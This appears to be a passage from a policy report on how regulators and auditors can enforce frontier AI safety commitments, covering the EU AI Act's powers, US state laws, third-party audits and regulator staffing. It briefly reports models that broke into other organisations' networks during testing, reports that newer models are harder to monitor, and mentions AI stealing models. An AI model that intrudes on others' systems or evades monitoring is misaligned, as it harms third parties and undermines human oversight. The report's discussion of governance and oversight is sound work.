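- Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The text in the European Commission's *Article 91* requires each request to mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
- Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.
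- Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to comply with its obligations or reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's access to the market, a power that Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, highlighted when enforcement began.
- Under Article 101, the Commission can fine companies for breaching the Act, giving misleading information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a required measure.

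Article 91 of the EU AI Act is enough for most record checks, and Article 92 allows the AI Office to run its own tests. Article 93 lets the European Commission act on a judgment that the remaining risk is too high. Under the same article, a company can offer commitments that the Commission then makes legally binding, which gives officials a way to turn a vague promise into a precise one. If the company breaks these commitments, the Commission can reopen the case. Officials negotiating them should insist on a deadline and a pass mark for each.

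The Implementing Regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It lets the Commission ask for access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for every level of access that the company's employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, which keeps the test questions secret.

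The Commission can appoint outside experts to run evaluations. It must consider their ties to AI companies, including any contracts from at least the past 12 months, and companies can object in writing to the choice of expert. These rules protect the experts' independence but may leave few candidates.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The reply can run to 50 pages plus annexes, and the company can ask to see the Commission's file. The company can also challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage.

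These procedures suit a dispute over whether a risk was acceptable, but they are slow and expensive for a report that arrived two days late. The Act has no small fixed penalty for lateness, and the Commission must weigh the nature, gravity and duration of a breach when it sets a fine. Missing a deadline under the Code isn't automatically a breach of the Act. Under current law, the AI Office could therefore automate its notices but not its fines. It may also struggle to retest a random sample of models each year, because Article 92 allows evaluations only when existing information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risk.

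### The first requests and the possible investigations

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, so the October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which Euronews described as the first use of the new powers, came later. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about Article 55. The AI Office also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models, which could make violations more likely to be detected.

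Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the August requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules, including companies that had not published the required summary of their training data. Anyone can confirm mechanically that a summary is missing.

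The Commission sent its safety questions to a smaller group of developers. It asked how they stopped people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored use after release. Written answers can reveal a missing policy, but a company could describe its security accurately and still have models that are easy to steal. The AI Office would need to use Article 92 to find out whether they are.

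*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, which ones affected the EU and what they had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information".

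The Commission may have to settle whether the AI Act applies before it can fine either company for these incidents. The Act exempts research, and both companies' models broke into other organisations during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

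There is a good case for applying the Act, because an exemption meant to protect experiments makes little sense once an experiment damages someone else's network. But the companies can reply that lawmakers chose to regulate models on the market and should change the text if they want to cover earlier stages. A court will probably have to settle this disagreement, since neither logs nor AI experts can. If the companies win, the EU will have much less power over the testing stage, when a company knows least about what its model can do.

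### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for large developers of frontier AI. The table draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Main duties | Start | Commitments it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | January 2026 | Publication and deadlines directly; tests and judgments if the framework promises them |
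| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | Mainly publication and deadlines |
| Illinois, Senate Bill 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Also commitments that depend on internal records, and more if the auditors are experts |

Senate Bill 53 turns a company's own promises into legal duties, including those that take a test or an expert to check. But it does much more to make companies keep their promises than to make those promises adequate, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. Anthropic's separate, thinner framework for California is consistent with that incentive. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex also showed that if a framework is ambiguous, the state's attorney general has to win an argument about its meaning before proving a breach.

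Fines under these laws are small relative to the developers' revenue. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation. Both laws' main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of revenue, and for a company with $20 billion it is 0.005%. Even if detection were certain, a single fine of that size would not deter a breach worth $5 million to the developer. Bad publicity, lawsuits and the loss of government contracts may be stronger deterrents.

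The Illinois audits raise the chance of detecting violations. An auditor who can read internal test logs may find a skipped evaluation that the public would not notice. The audits' value will depend on who the auditors are, what they can see and whether they are allowed to criticise a weak framework even if the company has followed it fully.

### Paying outsiders to review a company

Homewood and colleagues describe three ways an outside reviewer can assess whether a company follows its framework. One of their examples is the objective of keeping a safety case accurate after a model's release.

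1. The reviewer can grade the commitment as it stands, for example as "compliant", "partially compliant" or "noncompliant". This is cheap and easy to understand, but two reviewers may read the same words differently.
2. The company can translate the commitment into controls, and the reviewer tests a random selection of them. The controls might include naming two people to monitor the safety case and reviewing the threat model every quarter.
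3. The reviewer can rate how mature the company's process is on a scale from one to five. At level one the company mostly reacts to events, and at level three, a common target, it has a fully defined process that staff follow consistently.

Controls suit commitments that can be checked against a rule. A maturity scale accounts for quality better, but it costs more and relies more on the reviewer's judgment. Homewood and colleagues think such a scale is probably more than a compliance review needs. For commitments that depend on judgment, a reviewer could use controls to confirm that the company followed the right steps and have an expert assess the quality of its reasoning.

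They also rated six kinds of potential reviewer. The "Big Four" accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) scored high for risk management, compliance reviews, reputation and handling secrets, but low for knowledge of AI. AI evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research had high AI expertise but no experience of compliance reviews. Consulting firms, AI audit firms, security audit firms and law firms all had gaps too. A joint team could fill these gaps, but it costs more to set up and can make it unclear who is responsible for a mistake.

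The paper combines the options into three packages, and companies can mix them.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and several subject experts |
| What do they see? | Governance documents | Internal procedures and staff interviews as well | Daily operations and technical systems as well |
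| How do they assess? | They grade the framework's own wording | A short list of controls | A detailed list of controls |
| What does the public learn? | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Can a bad result delay a release? | No | Yes, in a few key areas | Yes, in more key areas |
| How often? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Homewood and colleagues consider the first two packages realistic for a leading company's first review. Outsiders learn very little from the minimalist one, because a company could fail its review and still truthfully announce that it was reviewed. Even in the comprehensive package, the company decides in advance which areas are important enough to delay a release. A yearly review can also miss several new models, so it makes sense to add reviews before major releases and after serious incidents.

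Anthropic's policy provides for a yearly outside review that covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer can confirm that the company published a Risk Report and sent it to the board, but doesn't judge whether the report's argument is right. Anthropic leaves that to the reviewers of its Risk Reports, but it has to bring them in only under certain conditions. The division is sensible, since someone who is good at checking records may not have the expertise to judge an argument about virology.

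*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. Level 2, recommended as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, requires more access to private information, relies less on the company's own statements and covers the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

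An assurance level measures how much reviewers had to take on trust, which is separate from what they examined. Investigators could check a company's procedures so thoroughly that forging records would be almost impossible, while an expert could judge whether a model is safe after reading only what the company chose to provide. The procedural review would deserve more confidence, although it answers a less important question. A published result should state both its assurance level and its scope. Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to list its assumptions and lapse when one stops being true, for example after the company changes the model.

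### More fixed rules or more discretion

Supporters of fixed rules want companies to know in advance what they must do, and they worry that regulators or experts will favour the companies they deal with. Supporters of discretion reply that rules for AI go out of date quickly and reward companies for doing the minimum.

Rules work well for specifying how to produce evidence, including when a report is due, how to draw samples and how long testers get with a model. These requirements don't become obsolete whenever a model improves. Deciding whether the evidence is good enough takes discretion, because the answer changes with the technology. If a regulator sets a numerical standard for that decision, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks, it should also set a date for reviewing the standard.

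### State inspectors or private auditors

Brundage and colleagues argue for private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, partly because governments may lack the expertise and speed to do all the auditing. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work from the proposal. The main objection is that companies choose and pay their auditors. Homewood and colleagues warn that auditors may be too lenient with a large client they want to keep.

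An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are paid matters a great deal. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

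Pollution readings are much easier to recheck than safety arguments, so the effect might be smaller for AI. But a regulator could still copy the design by assigning auditors, paying them from a levy on AI companies and repeating a sample of their work. Brundage and colleagues make related proposals, including a public-interest body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and a search for other ways to pay auditors. Private auditors could then do most of the routine work, while the state kept the power to test any model itself.

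### Evaluators inside companies

An evaluator who works inside a company can see decisions as staff make them, not just the documents they write afterwards. OpenAI's pilot with four outside organisations is an early attempt at this. Someone who attends the meetings before a release can notice that nobody answered an engineer's objection, which a yearly review would probably miss.

But evaluators who share an office with a company's staff may start to think like them, and may avoid criticism for fear of losing access. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the same problem with the inspectors it stations at every nuclear power plant, so it moves them to another plant after seven years at most. AI companies change so quickly that evaluators should probably move sooner.

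Who can end the arrangement is also crucial. If the company can end it, its evaluators are closer to advisers than inspectors. They can still find problems, but a regulator shouldn't treat their silence as evidence that there are none. A law could give evaluators the right to stay for a fixed term and to report serious concerns directly to the regulator.

### Whether regulators have the staff

A rough calculation shows why staffing matters. By this report's count, 29 of the Code's 32 Measures have a part that a rule can settle and 30 have a part that needs judgment. Suppose a regulator oversees ten companies and, for each company, each rule takes one hour to apply and each judgment takes an expert two weeks. The rules would take 290 hours a year, or about eight weeks of one person's time. The judgments would take 600 weeks, or 13 full-time experts. If the regulator had to repeat the judgments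 four times a year because of new models, it would need 52 experts.

The 100-person safety unit that the Code's chairs asked for could manage that, but only if about half its staff were experts of this kind. AI companies compete for the same people and can pay them much more. Outside experts can fill some of the gap. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

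Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including those about computing power and evaluation results. They also called for the Commission to use its full powers, including fines and removal from the market.

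Their request for capacity should come first, because a regulator that can't verify a claim will struggle to justify a fine. Until it has enough experts, it can automate the record checks and examine a few judgments properly each year, giving priority to the most dangerous models. Companies shouldn't know in advance which judgments it will examine. If it examined a random 30 of the 300 judgments in this example, each would have a 10% chance of review, but a company with 30 of them would have about a 96% chance of having at least one reviewed.
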